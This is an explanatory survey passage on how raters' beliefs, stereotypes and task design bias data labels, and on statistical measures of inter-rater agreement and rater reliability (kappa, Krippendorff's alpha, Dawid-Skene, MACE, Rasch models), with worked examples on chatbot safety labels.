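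A second study by the same team was closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 people, 571 posts and six raters per post. Raters who held racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts milder ratings. Belief in free speech no longer predicted how offensive raters found these posts, and its link with ratings of racism was not quite statistically significant. This time conservative raters found posts in African American English both more offensive and more racist, but many of these posts also contained vulgar words or slurs, so the raters may have objected to those words rather than the dialect. All of these results are correlations, since researchers can't randomly assign beliefs to raters.

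If beliefs matter more than demographic traits, a dataset might record more about its raters than age, gender and race. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, tested which personal facts help to predict judgements. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters decide whether the writer was in the wrong. A language model predicted each commenter's verdict from the post and from things the commenter had written elsewhere on the forum. About 70% of verdicts favour the writer, so a model can reach 70% accuracy by always giving that answer. The F1 score, here averaged over the two verdicts, is more informative:

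| Information about the commenter | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.560 |
| Comments about relationships | 0.560 |
| Comments about experiences | 0.561 |
| Comments stating attitudes | 0.574 |
| Comments with demographic facts | 0.586 |
| Five comments picked at random | 0.581 |
| Five comments most similar to the post | 0.626 |

Demographic facts were the most useful of the four categories. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but the category was very broad. It included any statement of identity, such as being happily married or an omnivore, and the model used these more often than age or gender. Even so, demographic facts were hardly more useful than five random comments. The person's comments about similar situations helped most, and about three quarters of those fit none of the four categories. This suggests that a few of a rater's earlier judgements on related items may be more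 useful than a long questionnaire. However, the commenters were volunteers who chose which conflicts to judge, and hired raters may be less predictable.

### Stereotypes about the people in the text

A rater's view of the group that a post attacks may also affect the label. Psychologists often describe stereotypes on two scales, warmth (how friendly and well-meaning a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) used these scales to compare 857 Americans' stereotypes with their labels. About half were Democrats and half Republicans.

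Participants first rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence on an eight-point scale. The first three ratings made up the warmth score, and intelligence alone measured competence. Participants then read a definition of hate speech and labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers had picked posts on which earlier raters disagreed, where a stereotype can most easily change the decision.

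Participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave the group for competence. Their ratings of the group's warmth made no significant difference. Someone who gives a group the lowest mark for competence and labels three of the seven posts about it as hate speech would be expected to label about 3.7 if they gave it the highest mark.

The researchers also report that raters disagreed more with others about groups they considered less competent. The true result may be the opposite, because the published formula for disagreement counts the people a rater agreed with.

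The data fit the explanation that people overlook attacks on groups they look down on, but a rater's politics could also produce the pattern. Someone on the left may think more highly of immigrants and also be quicker to label a post about them as hate speech, without one causing the other. A better test would randomly swap the names of groups in otherwise identical posts.

The link was reversed in a larger collection of 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants. An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), reports that the assistants, by majority vote, labelled fewer posts as hateful when the posts mentioned groups with a reputation for competence. The researchers had not asked the assistants about their views, so they inferred the stereotypes from how often words occur together in Wikipedia. They suggest that the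 assistants learned in training to look out for groups that are common targets of hate. A simpler explanation is that people on Gab attack some groups more than others, in which case the labels would differ even if the assistants held no stereotypes. The larger study is therefore weak evidence about raters, and the correlation in the smaller study is only modest.

### Guessing what offends other people

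In many labelling tasks, raters judge whether a text would offend people in general or a particular group, so they have to guess at other people's reactions. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) call this vicarious offence and measure how well Americans predict what offends people of other political affiliations. They collected labels for 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Each comment had 20 raters, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each rater said whether the comment offended them and whether it would offend people of the other two affiliations.

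Because each affiliation also labelled the comments for itself, the guesses can be compared with real answers. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. On general political comments, the results were:

| Whose offence raters guessed | Accuracy of the first guessing group | Accuracy of the second guessing group | Agreement between the two guessing groups |
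|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats 0.37 | Independents 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Democrats | Republicans 0.38 | Independents 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Independents | Republicans 0.37 | Democrats 0.43 | 0.37 |

Democrats and Independents agreed more with each other about what offends Republicans than either group agreed with Republicans. Both groups seem to share a partly wrong picture of Republicans. If a company had only Democratic and Independent raters, their labels on this question would look fairly consistent, and hiring more of them would not correct the shared error. A rater pool can easily skew this way without quotas. In a pilot that had none, 66% of the workers who signed up were Democrats and 23% were Republicans.

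Majority votes of about six people are noisy, which lowers every figure in the table. However, noise is unlikely to explain the Republican row, because it also lowers agreement between the guessing groups.

The results on comments about abortion look more dramatic but deserve less trust. Republicans and Independents agreed well with each other about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but their guesses matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance. Weerasooriya and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand Democrats. However, agreement on these comments was close to zero in every comparison involving Democratic raters' labels, including their guesses about everyone else. Careless raters or a mistake in matching labels to comments would produce the same pattern, so the general comments are safer evidence.

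Raters may also change their standard when they think about others. In Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), *Just a strange pic*, 637 people judged AI-generated images, each seeing about 50 of a set of 1,000 along with the prompts behind them. They scored how harmful they found each image, and how harmful others would find it, from 0 to 4. Every demographic group gave higher scores for others than for itself, but by different amounts:

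| | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White raters | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black raters | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

The gap between Black and White raters is 0.39 points when they answer for themselves and 0.19 when they answer for others. The gap between men and women shrinks from 0.21 to 0.08. A project that asks only about "others" will therefore find smaller group differences than one that asks about the rater. The smaller gaps don't mean that the groups agree about harm, because raters may be imagining the same general public or different people who they think would react similarly. The researchers did not ask whom raters had in mind.

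Raters could leave comments, and the 5,372 they wrote show some of this reasoning. For an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint, one rater warned that "without the explanations people will think its blood stains". This rater knew it was paint but judged the image on behalf of someone who had not seen the prompt. Other raters mentioned that an image might revive trauma in people who had lived through a similar event. A third of the participants wrote no comments and 14% wrote more than 20 each, so the comments are useful for finding reasons that the labels leave out, but not for estimating how common those reasons are.

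### Wording, answer options, examples and order

Changing the question can change the label. In the 2019 tweet experiment, workers who saw no extra information rated 26.9% of the tweets in African American English as offensive to them and 42.5% as possibly offensive to anyone. The same workers answered both questions about the same tweets, so neither their backgrounds nor the content can explain the difference. If a dataset labels tweets only as "offensive", readers can't tell which question the raters answered.

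The answer options also affect the labels. These workers could reply "maybe", and 25.1% did when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone. Counting only "yes" as offensive gives 42.5% offensive labels, and counting "maybe" as well gives 67.6%. Sap and colleagues scored "maybe" as half a "yes", which gives an average of 0.55. A task with only "yes" and "no" would have forced the undecided workers to choose, and it is unclear from these figures which answer they would have picked.

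Raters sometimes judge things they were not asked to judge. In the image study, Wang and colleagues told raters to focus on the image, but some judged the prompt as well. One wrote that the image was not harmful "but the prompt definitely is." Others treated a badly drawn face as a sign of pain, although the instructions did not cover image quality. Wang and colleagues write in the abstract that the guidelines influenced which images raters flagged, but they did not compare different guidelines, so the study cannot show this.

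The examples in instructions can have more influence than their author intends. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 benchmarks whose questions crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions with an average of about eight examples. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the workers' questions. In one benchmark, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, as did 59% of the workers' questions.

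Some overlap would occur even if workers ignored the examples, because certain phrases suit certain tasks, such as "how long" for questions about the length of an event. Parmar and colleagues therefore compared questions written with and without examples for two of the benchmarks, and the dominant pattern was much less common without examples. This comparison is better evidence that the examples caused the repetition than the counts from all 14 benchmarks are.

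Parmar and colleagues also trained models on seven of the benchmarks and tested them separately on questions with and without the dominant pattern. Smaller models scored about 7% lower on the questions without it, and larger models about 3% lower. Most test questions followed the pattern, so the overall scores overstated how well the models could do the task.

Parmar and colleagues studied people who write items, and examples may have a weaker effect on people who only label them. Still, if every example of an unsafe reply is an insult, a whole panel may label the polite advice about sleeping tablets as safe, just as it might with vague instructions. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied collection of examples. In labelling, different examples would then influence different raters, so more of that influence would average out.

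The order of questions and labelling can create a similar problem. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had participants rate the intelligence of social groups before labelling posts about them, which may have brought stereotypes to mind. Sap and colleagues asked about attitudes after the labelling, so the posts may have affected the answers. Randomly assigning half of the participants to each order would have shown how much the order mattered.

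The order of the items can also affect their labels. A mildly rude comment may look harmless after ten vicious ones and offensive after ten friendly ones. If every rater sees the items in the same order, this contrast affects the same comments each time, and adding raters will not remove it. Shuffling the items separately for each rater varies the contrasts, so they partly cancel out. If raters grow milder as they work, shuffling will not make them stricter, but it will keep the same items from always getting the mildest labels.

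## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest check on a set of labels is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two people give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance agreement inflates it. Two people who mark replies "safe" or "unsafe" by tossing a coin will agree on about half of them. If they pick at random from three options, they will agree on about a third, so a task with fewer options looks more reliable.

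Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) discuss a case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

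### Correcting for chance

An agreement coefficient compares the agreement between raters with what chance would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Kappa is (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae), where Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected if each rater used each label just as often but assigned the labels to items at random. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

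Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of 100 replies, so the observed agreement, Ao, is 0.92. Each rater says "safe" 94% of the time. By chance, both would say "safe" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of replies and "unsafe" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so the agreement expected by chance, Ae, is 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

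Now suppose the replies are more evenly mixed. The raters agree that 46 replies are safe and 46 are unsafe, and they still disagree on the other eight, four each way. Each label makes up half of each rater's answers, so Ae is only 0.5 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84. The raters agree on 92% of the replies in both cases.

### When one label is rare

The fall from 0.84 to 0.29 illustrates the prevalence problem, which affects any evaluation where most items get the same label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes an extreme case. Two raters checked the output of a system that tracks AI harms through social media comments, and they judged nearly all of it correct. On some subsets, one rater labeled every item "correct", and kappa was 0.000. Kappa is 0 in such cases because observed agreement equals chance agreement. For example, if one rater always says "correct" and the other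 says it 95% of the time, both are 95%.

Statisticians have proposed coefficients that fall less in such cases. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that raters labeling by chance would use every label equally often. With two labels it equals 2 × Ao − 1, so it depends only on the observed agreement. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two labels, that term is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the share of all labels that are "unsafe". Chance agreement in AC1 is therefore highest when the labels are evenly split and falls as one label becomes more common, the reverse of what happens in kappa.

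The last row of this table adds two raters who don't read the replies and simply mark a random 6% as unsafe:

| | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe replies | 92% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Evenly mixed replies | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mostly safe replies, random labels | 89% | 0 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Raters who read nothing can reach an AC1 of 0.87, which is a serious objection to using AC1 alone. *Move Fast and Mend Things* interprets its high AC1 values as strong reliability, but so few of the outputs were incorrect that these values are little evidence that the raters would have recognised an incorrect one.

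Artstein and Poesio argue that the low kappa is justified, because raters are reliable only if they can tell the categories apart. In the worked example, rater A called six replies unsafe and rater B agreed about only two of them. When one label is rare, kappa is close to this share (2/6, or 0.33). A company testing a safety filter needs to know how well raters agree about the unsafe replies, and the 92% agreement across all replies doesn't show how poor that is.

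Kappa's main weakness here is that it depends on very few items. If the raters had agreed that two of the disputed replies were unsafe, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. In the evenly mixed set, the same change would have raised it only from 0.84 to 0.88. According to Artstein and Poesio, Klaus Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough that raters would be expected to agree on each category at least five times by chance. When 6% of labels are "unsafe", that takes about 1,400 items. Adding extra unsafe replies to the sample is cheaper, but the resulting kappa applies to the enriched sample and not to ordinary traffic.

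When the labels are fairly balanced, the choice of coefficient makes little difference. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), raters judged whether articles were about economic policy uncertainty, and about 61% were. Across 120 articles with two labels each, a form of kappa was 0.74, PABAK was 0.75 and AC1 was 0.76. Agreement varied much more between pairs of raters than between coefficients. One pair had a kappa of 0.47 and another 0.90, though each pair shared only 40 articles and the lower figure has a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.73.

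### More raters, missing labels and numerical scales

Cohen's kappa only works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each item. If three of five raters call a reply unsafe and two call it safe, four of the ten possible pairs agree, so agreement on that item is 40%. Fleiss' kappa also calculates chance agreement from all the raters' labels combined, whereas Cohen's uses how often each rater uses each label.

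Cohen's kappa uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one rater is stricter than the other, which offsets some of their disagreement. Artstein and Poesio recommend estimating chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels when the question is whether other raters would reproduce those labels, since a difference in severity makes labels less reproducible. The two methods usually give similar results. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with 70% agreement, the pooled coefficient is 0.341 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348.

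Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It measures disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (Do / De)

Do is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item, and De is the average disagreement between any two labels in the whole dataset. For unordered categories, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. In the worked example, the raters differ on 8 of 100 replies, so Do is 0.08. About 11.3% of all possible pairs of the 200 labels have one "safe" and one "unsafe", so De is about 0.113. Alpha is then 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, or about 0.29, almost the same as kappa.

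The advantage of alpha is that researchers can define disagreement to suit the scale. On a five-point scale, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four raters and 12 items, with seven of the 48 possible labels missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the values 1 to 5 are treated as unrelated names, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are evenly spaced numbers. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which definition of disagreement they used.

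For numerical scores, researchers can also use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes its several versions. Suppose one rater always scores one point higher than another. A version that measures consistency ignores the constant gap and gives 1, while a version that measures absolute agreement gives a lower value. Consistency is enough if the scores are only used to rank models that the same raters have all judged, but absolute agreement matters if there is a pass mark, such as 4, because the extra point can change whether an item passes.

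James and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, both sort the coefficients by the data they suit:

| Coefficient | Raters | Kind of label | Handles missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several, with the same number per item | Unordered categories | No |
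| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks or numbers | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered categories | Yes |

Crowdsourced datasets usually have many raters who each see only some of the items, so alpha is often the natural choice.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.8 as good and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. These figures come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, a method of coding newspapers, speeches and other texts to draw conclusions from them. Jean Carletta introduced the two values to computational linguistics in a 1996 paper. Krippendorff had proposed 0.67 only tentatively, for tentative conclusions, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", as Artstein and Poesio report.

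Landis and Koch (1977) proposed a more lenient scale, which calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". A coefficient of 0.65 is substantial on their scale but unacceptable on the stricter one. Artstein and Poesio describe choosing a threshold as "little more than a black art". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses a lenient threshold, giving 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong.

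Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that such cut-offs suited earlier work, in which two graduate students followed detailed guidelines to label a balanced set of texts. Crowdsourced raters have more varied backgrounds, many tasks are subjective, and the category of interest is often rare. They put typical agreement values at 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. They also point out that some of the most cited datasets in AI, including ImageNet, never reported agreement.

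Careful raters can fall far below 0.8 because they hold different opinions. Suppose opinion on every reply is split 80 to 20, with half of the replies leaning "safe" and half "unsafe". Two raters agree on a reply with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Chance agreement is 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36, although nobody has made a mistake. To reach 0.8, the project would have to drop the contested replies, replace the dissenting raters or write rules that dictate the answer. Strict rules make sense if the company has a policy to enforce, but they remove the differences of opinion it needs to see if it wants to know what people think.

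Recent datasets fit this pattern. In ModelCitizens, the collection of posts about eight social groups, Suvarna and colleagues found alphas from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. They call this moderate agreement, though six of the eight values would count as only "fair" on the 1977 scale. Both noise and differences between the ratings of group members and outsiders lower these values. The judgement was more factual for the Polish articles, which had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74, and alpha would be almost identical.

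*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports Cohen's kappas of 0.31 to 0.41 for pairs drawn from four raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another. These kappas are too low for the labels to be usable by the customary cut-offs. Chew and colleagues analysed four people's judgements on the same kind of task and found that certain pairs of raters consistently accepted or rejected each other's labels, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce. A low coefficient is therefore a reason to examine the disagreements before discarding the data.

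### Does a rater agree with themselves?

None of these coefficients, as researchers normally use them, shows whether a rater would give the same answer twice. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested this with 22 German speakers who were also fluent in English. The raters marked 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later:

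| Labels compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two different raters | 64.2% | 0.28 |
| One rater on two occasions | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| The majority of all raters on two occasions | 88.4% | 0.77 |

These kappas can be read roughly as shares of the variation in the labels. On that reading, about 28% comes from differences between the texts that raters agree on, and another 21% (0.49 − 0.28) comes from stable differences between raters. The remaining 51% is momentary error, which changes when the same person answers again. The majority label is steadier because much of this error averages out across raters, but it still changed on about one text in nine.

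Raters saw half of the repeated texts in the other language the second time, but they were no less consistent on these (76.9% agreement, against 72.3% for texts repeated in the same language). Individual consistency ranged from 20% to 91.6%. A rater who tossed a coin would repeat about half of their labels, so the rater at 20% may have confused the two answer options on one occasion.

Few researchers check whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported raters' agreement with themselves, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Most of those 56 papers repeated the items within a single session, when raters may remember their earlier answers.

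Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would show why people disagree. Raters who differ from each other but repeat their own labels probably hold different views, while raters who also contradict themselves are more likely to be facing an ambiguous item or not paying attention. The idea is sensible, but their test did not confirm it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories did not significantly match the agreement figures. The test was weak, however, because the two researchers agreed poorly with each other about the categories, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

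Experience with a task does not guarantee consistency either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), the designer of a labelling scheme applied it to the same three Sumerian myths several times, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between these rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29. Often the designer had used nearly the same sequence of labels but started each one a passage earlier or later, which kappa counts as complete disagreement. The study tested only one person, so it cannot show how common this is.

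### Agreement within a uniform pool

High agreement may also mean that the raters share a bias. Suppose that 20 of 100 replies are rude, 20 give dangerous medical advice and 60 are harmless. Two raters who take "unsafe" to mean rude will agree on every reply, and kappa will be 1, although they miss half of the unsafe replies. Replacing one of them with a rater who recognises both kinds of unsafe reply lowers agreement to 80 replies and kappa to 0.55. The labels have improved, but a project that selects raters for high agreement would reject the new rater.

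James warns that a uniform group of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share. Artstein and Poesio point out that long-standing collaborators may also agree because they know what the research is for, in which case outsiders with only the written instructions could not reproduce their labels.

Two raters agreed almost perfectly when they originally labelled the hateful texts in the bilingual experiment. On the English versions, the majority label of 22 new raters matched the original label only 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. The original pair had evidently settled on a reading that a wider group did not share, which could not be seen from their agreement alone.

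Wong and colleagues propose having a second pool label the same items and measuring agreement between the pools. Their coefficient, cross-kappa, has the same form as alpha, except that every pair of labels contains one from each pool. Because noise within the pools lowers cross-kappa too, they also calculate an adjusted version:

adjusted cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa in pool 1 × kappa in pool 2)

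This is close to 1 when raters from different pools agree about as well as raters from the same pool.

They tried it on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. The videos and the form were the same in each city:

| Emotion | Pools | Kappa in pool 1 | Kappa in pool 2 | Cross-kappa | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
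| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest agreed about sadness almost as well across the two cities as within them. For contentment, raters within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well, but the two groups did not agree with each other. The Kuala Lumpur raters did not agree with the Budapest raters either, while the Mexico City and Budapest raters agreed moderately well (0.27).

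Of the three pools, Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement on all five emotions that Wong and colleagues report in detail. A team that judged the pools by kappa alone would have chosen Kuala Lumpur's labels, including its contentment labels, which neither of the other cities shared. The data cannot show which city labeled the faces correctly, or whether the raters understood the word "contentment" differently.

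The adjusted figure needs careful interpretation when agreement within the pools is very low. The 0.90 for contemplation comes from dividing one very small number by another, and Wong and colleagues had not yet calculated confidence intervals for it. A second pool also costs money, although they suggest that relabelling a random subset is enough. The comparison exposes only biases that the pools do not share, so it would miss a bias caused by vague instructions given to both.

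## How can bias be told apart from carelessness and honest disagreement?

An agreement coefficient shows how much raters disagree but not why. A strict rater, a careless rater and a rater with an unusual but considered opinion can all lower it by the same amount. To tell them apart, researchers look for patterns in each rater's labels. A strict rater gives lower scores than the others on many kinds of items. A careless rater's disagreements have little to do with the items. A rater with a considered opinion disagrees on certain items and would label them the same way if asked again.

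The statistical methods for finding these patterns make different assumptions. The oldest assumes that every item has one correct answer, so it counts honest disagreement as error.

### Estimating error rates and true labels together

A team usually knows neither the correct answers nor the raters' error rates. If it knew the answers, it could count each rater's errors, and if it knew the error rates, it could weight the labels to work out the most likely answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both the answers and the error rates from the labels alone. The paper dealt with medical records, where nobody may have the patient's true answer. The method needs a record of which rater gave which label, and the raters must have items in common.

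One round of the method is easy to follow on an invented set of ten chatbot replies. Raters A, B and C have no medical training, D and E are nurses, and F is not paying attention:

| Replies | A, B and C | D and E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four threats | All unsafe | All unsafe | 3 unsafe, 1 safe |
| Two about drug doses | Both safe | Both unsafe | Both safe |
| Four harmless replies | All safe | All safe | 1 unsafe, 3 safe |

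*DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom and other states, describes the procedure in four steps. The first is to guess the correct answers, here by majority vote, which labels the four threats unsafe and the other six replies safe.

The second step is to work out each rater's error rates from those guesses. A, B and C have made no errors. D and E have each called two of the six "safe" replies unsafe. F has missed one of the four unsafe replies and flagged one of the six safe ones. With so few labels, it is wise to add one imaginary label of each kind to every count, since an error rate of exactly zero would mean that a rater can never be wrong. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* warns that the classical estimation often produces such implausible zeros. The rates are then:

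| | A, B and C | D and E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of calling a safe reply unsafe | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| Chance of calling an unsafe reply safe | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The third step is to recompute the answers using these rates. For example, D and E labelled one of the replies about doses unsafe, while A, B, C and F labelled it safe. If the reply is unsafe, then A, B, C and F missed it, and the chance of this set of labels is (1/6)³ × (5/6)² × (2/6), or about 0.001. If it is safe, then D and E raised a false alarm, and the chance is (7/8)³ × (3/8)² × (6/8), or about 0.071. Since 40% of the replies currently count as unsafe, the probability that this one is unsafe is about 1%. The fourth step is to repeat the second and third until the results settle.

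A third of the raters called the reply unsafe, yet after one round the model gives that answer a 1% chance of being correct. The nurses also have the highest false-alarm rate in the table, higher even than the inattentive rater's. They agree with each other on every reply, which should count in their favour, but the model cannot use this agreement. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, it assumes that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, so it treats the nurses' matching labels as two errors that happen to coincide. If nurses had outnumbered laypeople in the pool, the same calculation would have made the laypeople look unreliable.

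*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model with a stronger assumption. In MACE, raters always give the correct label when they try, and otherwise pick a label by habit, without regard to the item. Each rater gets a trust score, the estimated share of items on which they tried. In the example, with the majority answers taken as correct, A, B and C would score 1, the nurses 0.67 and F 0.58. Under this model, the only possible explanation for the nurses flagging a third of the "safe" replies is that they clicked "unsafe" without trying a third of the time.

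MACE does well on tasks that have right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested it on crowd labels that Snow and colleagues had collected in 2008, for which expert answers exist. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, MACE's trust scores correlated at 0.91 with the workers' real accuracy, compared with 0.70 for each worker's average kappa with the others. MACE's answers were 93% accurate, compared with 90% for majority vote. But *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that majority vote is robust to wrong model assumptions, while the Dawid–Skene method is sensitive to them.

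### Filters that remove the wrong people

Many projects use scores like these to decide whose labels to discard. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on two datasets in which earlier researchers had already identified the careless raters through separate quality checks. The DICES set of 350 chatbot conversations had 19 careless raters out of 123, and a survey of crowdworkers' opinions about their work had 40 out of 207. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE score, by average kappa, and by CrowdTruth, which penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters a few at a time.

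On the survey, no filter beat keeping every rater, which classifies 81% of them correctly. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat keeping everyone only when they removed less than 10% of the raters, and they did best when they removed 2 to 4%. After removing more than about 5%, every filter moved the average labels away from those of the careful raters. CrowdTruth discarded the most variety of opinion.

The filters failed because most careless raters' labels looked like everyone else's. The few careless raters who stood out had given nearly the same answer every time, whereas the filters mostly penalise people who disagree with other raters. If the consensus is that 94% of a set of replies are safe, a rater who clicks "safe" every time matches it on 94% of them, and will rank above an attentive rater who objects to one in ten of the replies that others accept.

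Filtering raters by disagreement may also affect research on group differences. Fleisig and colleagues mention that Pei and Jurgens used MACE to exclude raters from POPQUORN, the dataset with a representative American sample. If some of those raters were honest dissenters, the remaining labels understate how much people differ. When a team filters this way and then reports that its raters mostly agree, the filtering has produced part of that agreement.

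### Placing raters and items on one scale

Measurement models allow for careful raters giving different labels. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) applied one to 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 American crowdworkers. The crowdworkers answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it supported genocide, rather than only whether it was hate speech. Researchers in education use the same kind of model, the many-facet Rasch model, to adjust for strict and lenient examiners.

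For each question, the model gives the odds that a rater picks a certain answer, such as "strongly agree", over the next milder one, "agree":

log odds = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − height of the step

A question about genocide is more "difficult" than one about respect because a comment must be more hateful to get a "yes". The step is how much more hateful a comment must be to move from one answer to the next. The rater's threshold is how hateful a comment must be before that rater reacts. The published papers confusingly call this threshold "severity", even though a rater with a high value gives milder labels.

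Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, and the question's difficulty and the step are both 0. A rater with a threshold of 0 has log odds of 1, or a 73% chance, of giving the more hateful answer. A rater with a threshold of 2 has log odds of −1, or a 27% chance. These two will often disagree, though neither is careless. Kennedy and colleagues therefore require each rater to apply their own threshold consistently, not to agree with other raters.

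Carelessness then shows up as a poor fit to the model. If a rater passes the worst comments and flags the mildest, no single threshold can explain their labels. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, along with other quality checks, to remove such raters. A rater who honestly disagrees can also fit badly if they react strongly to one topic but not to others, so it makes sense to look at a poorly fitting rater's labels before deleting them.

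The method requires overlap between the comments that different raters see. If one rater sees only vile comments and another only mild ones, the model cannot separate the raters' strictness from the severity of the comments. Each worker therefore rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, and the researchers distributed the ordinary comments so that chains of shared comments linked the raters. The estimated thresholds had a reliability of 94%, which is high for workers who rated only 26 comments each.

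The thresholds are only relative, however. If every comment's hatefulness and every rater's threshold rose by 1, the equation would give the same probabilities. We therefore cannot tell from the labels whether the whole pool is too lenient or the comments are milder than they seem.

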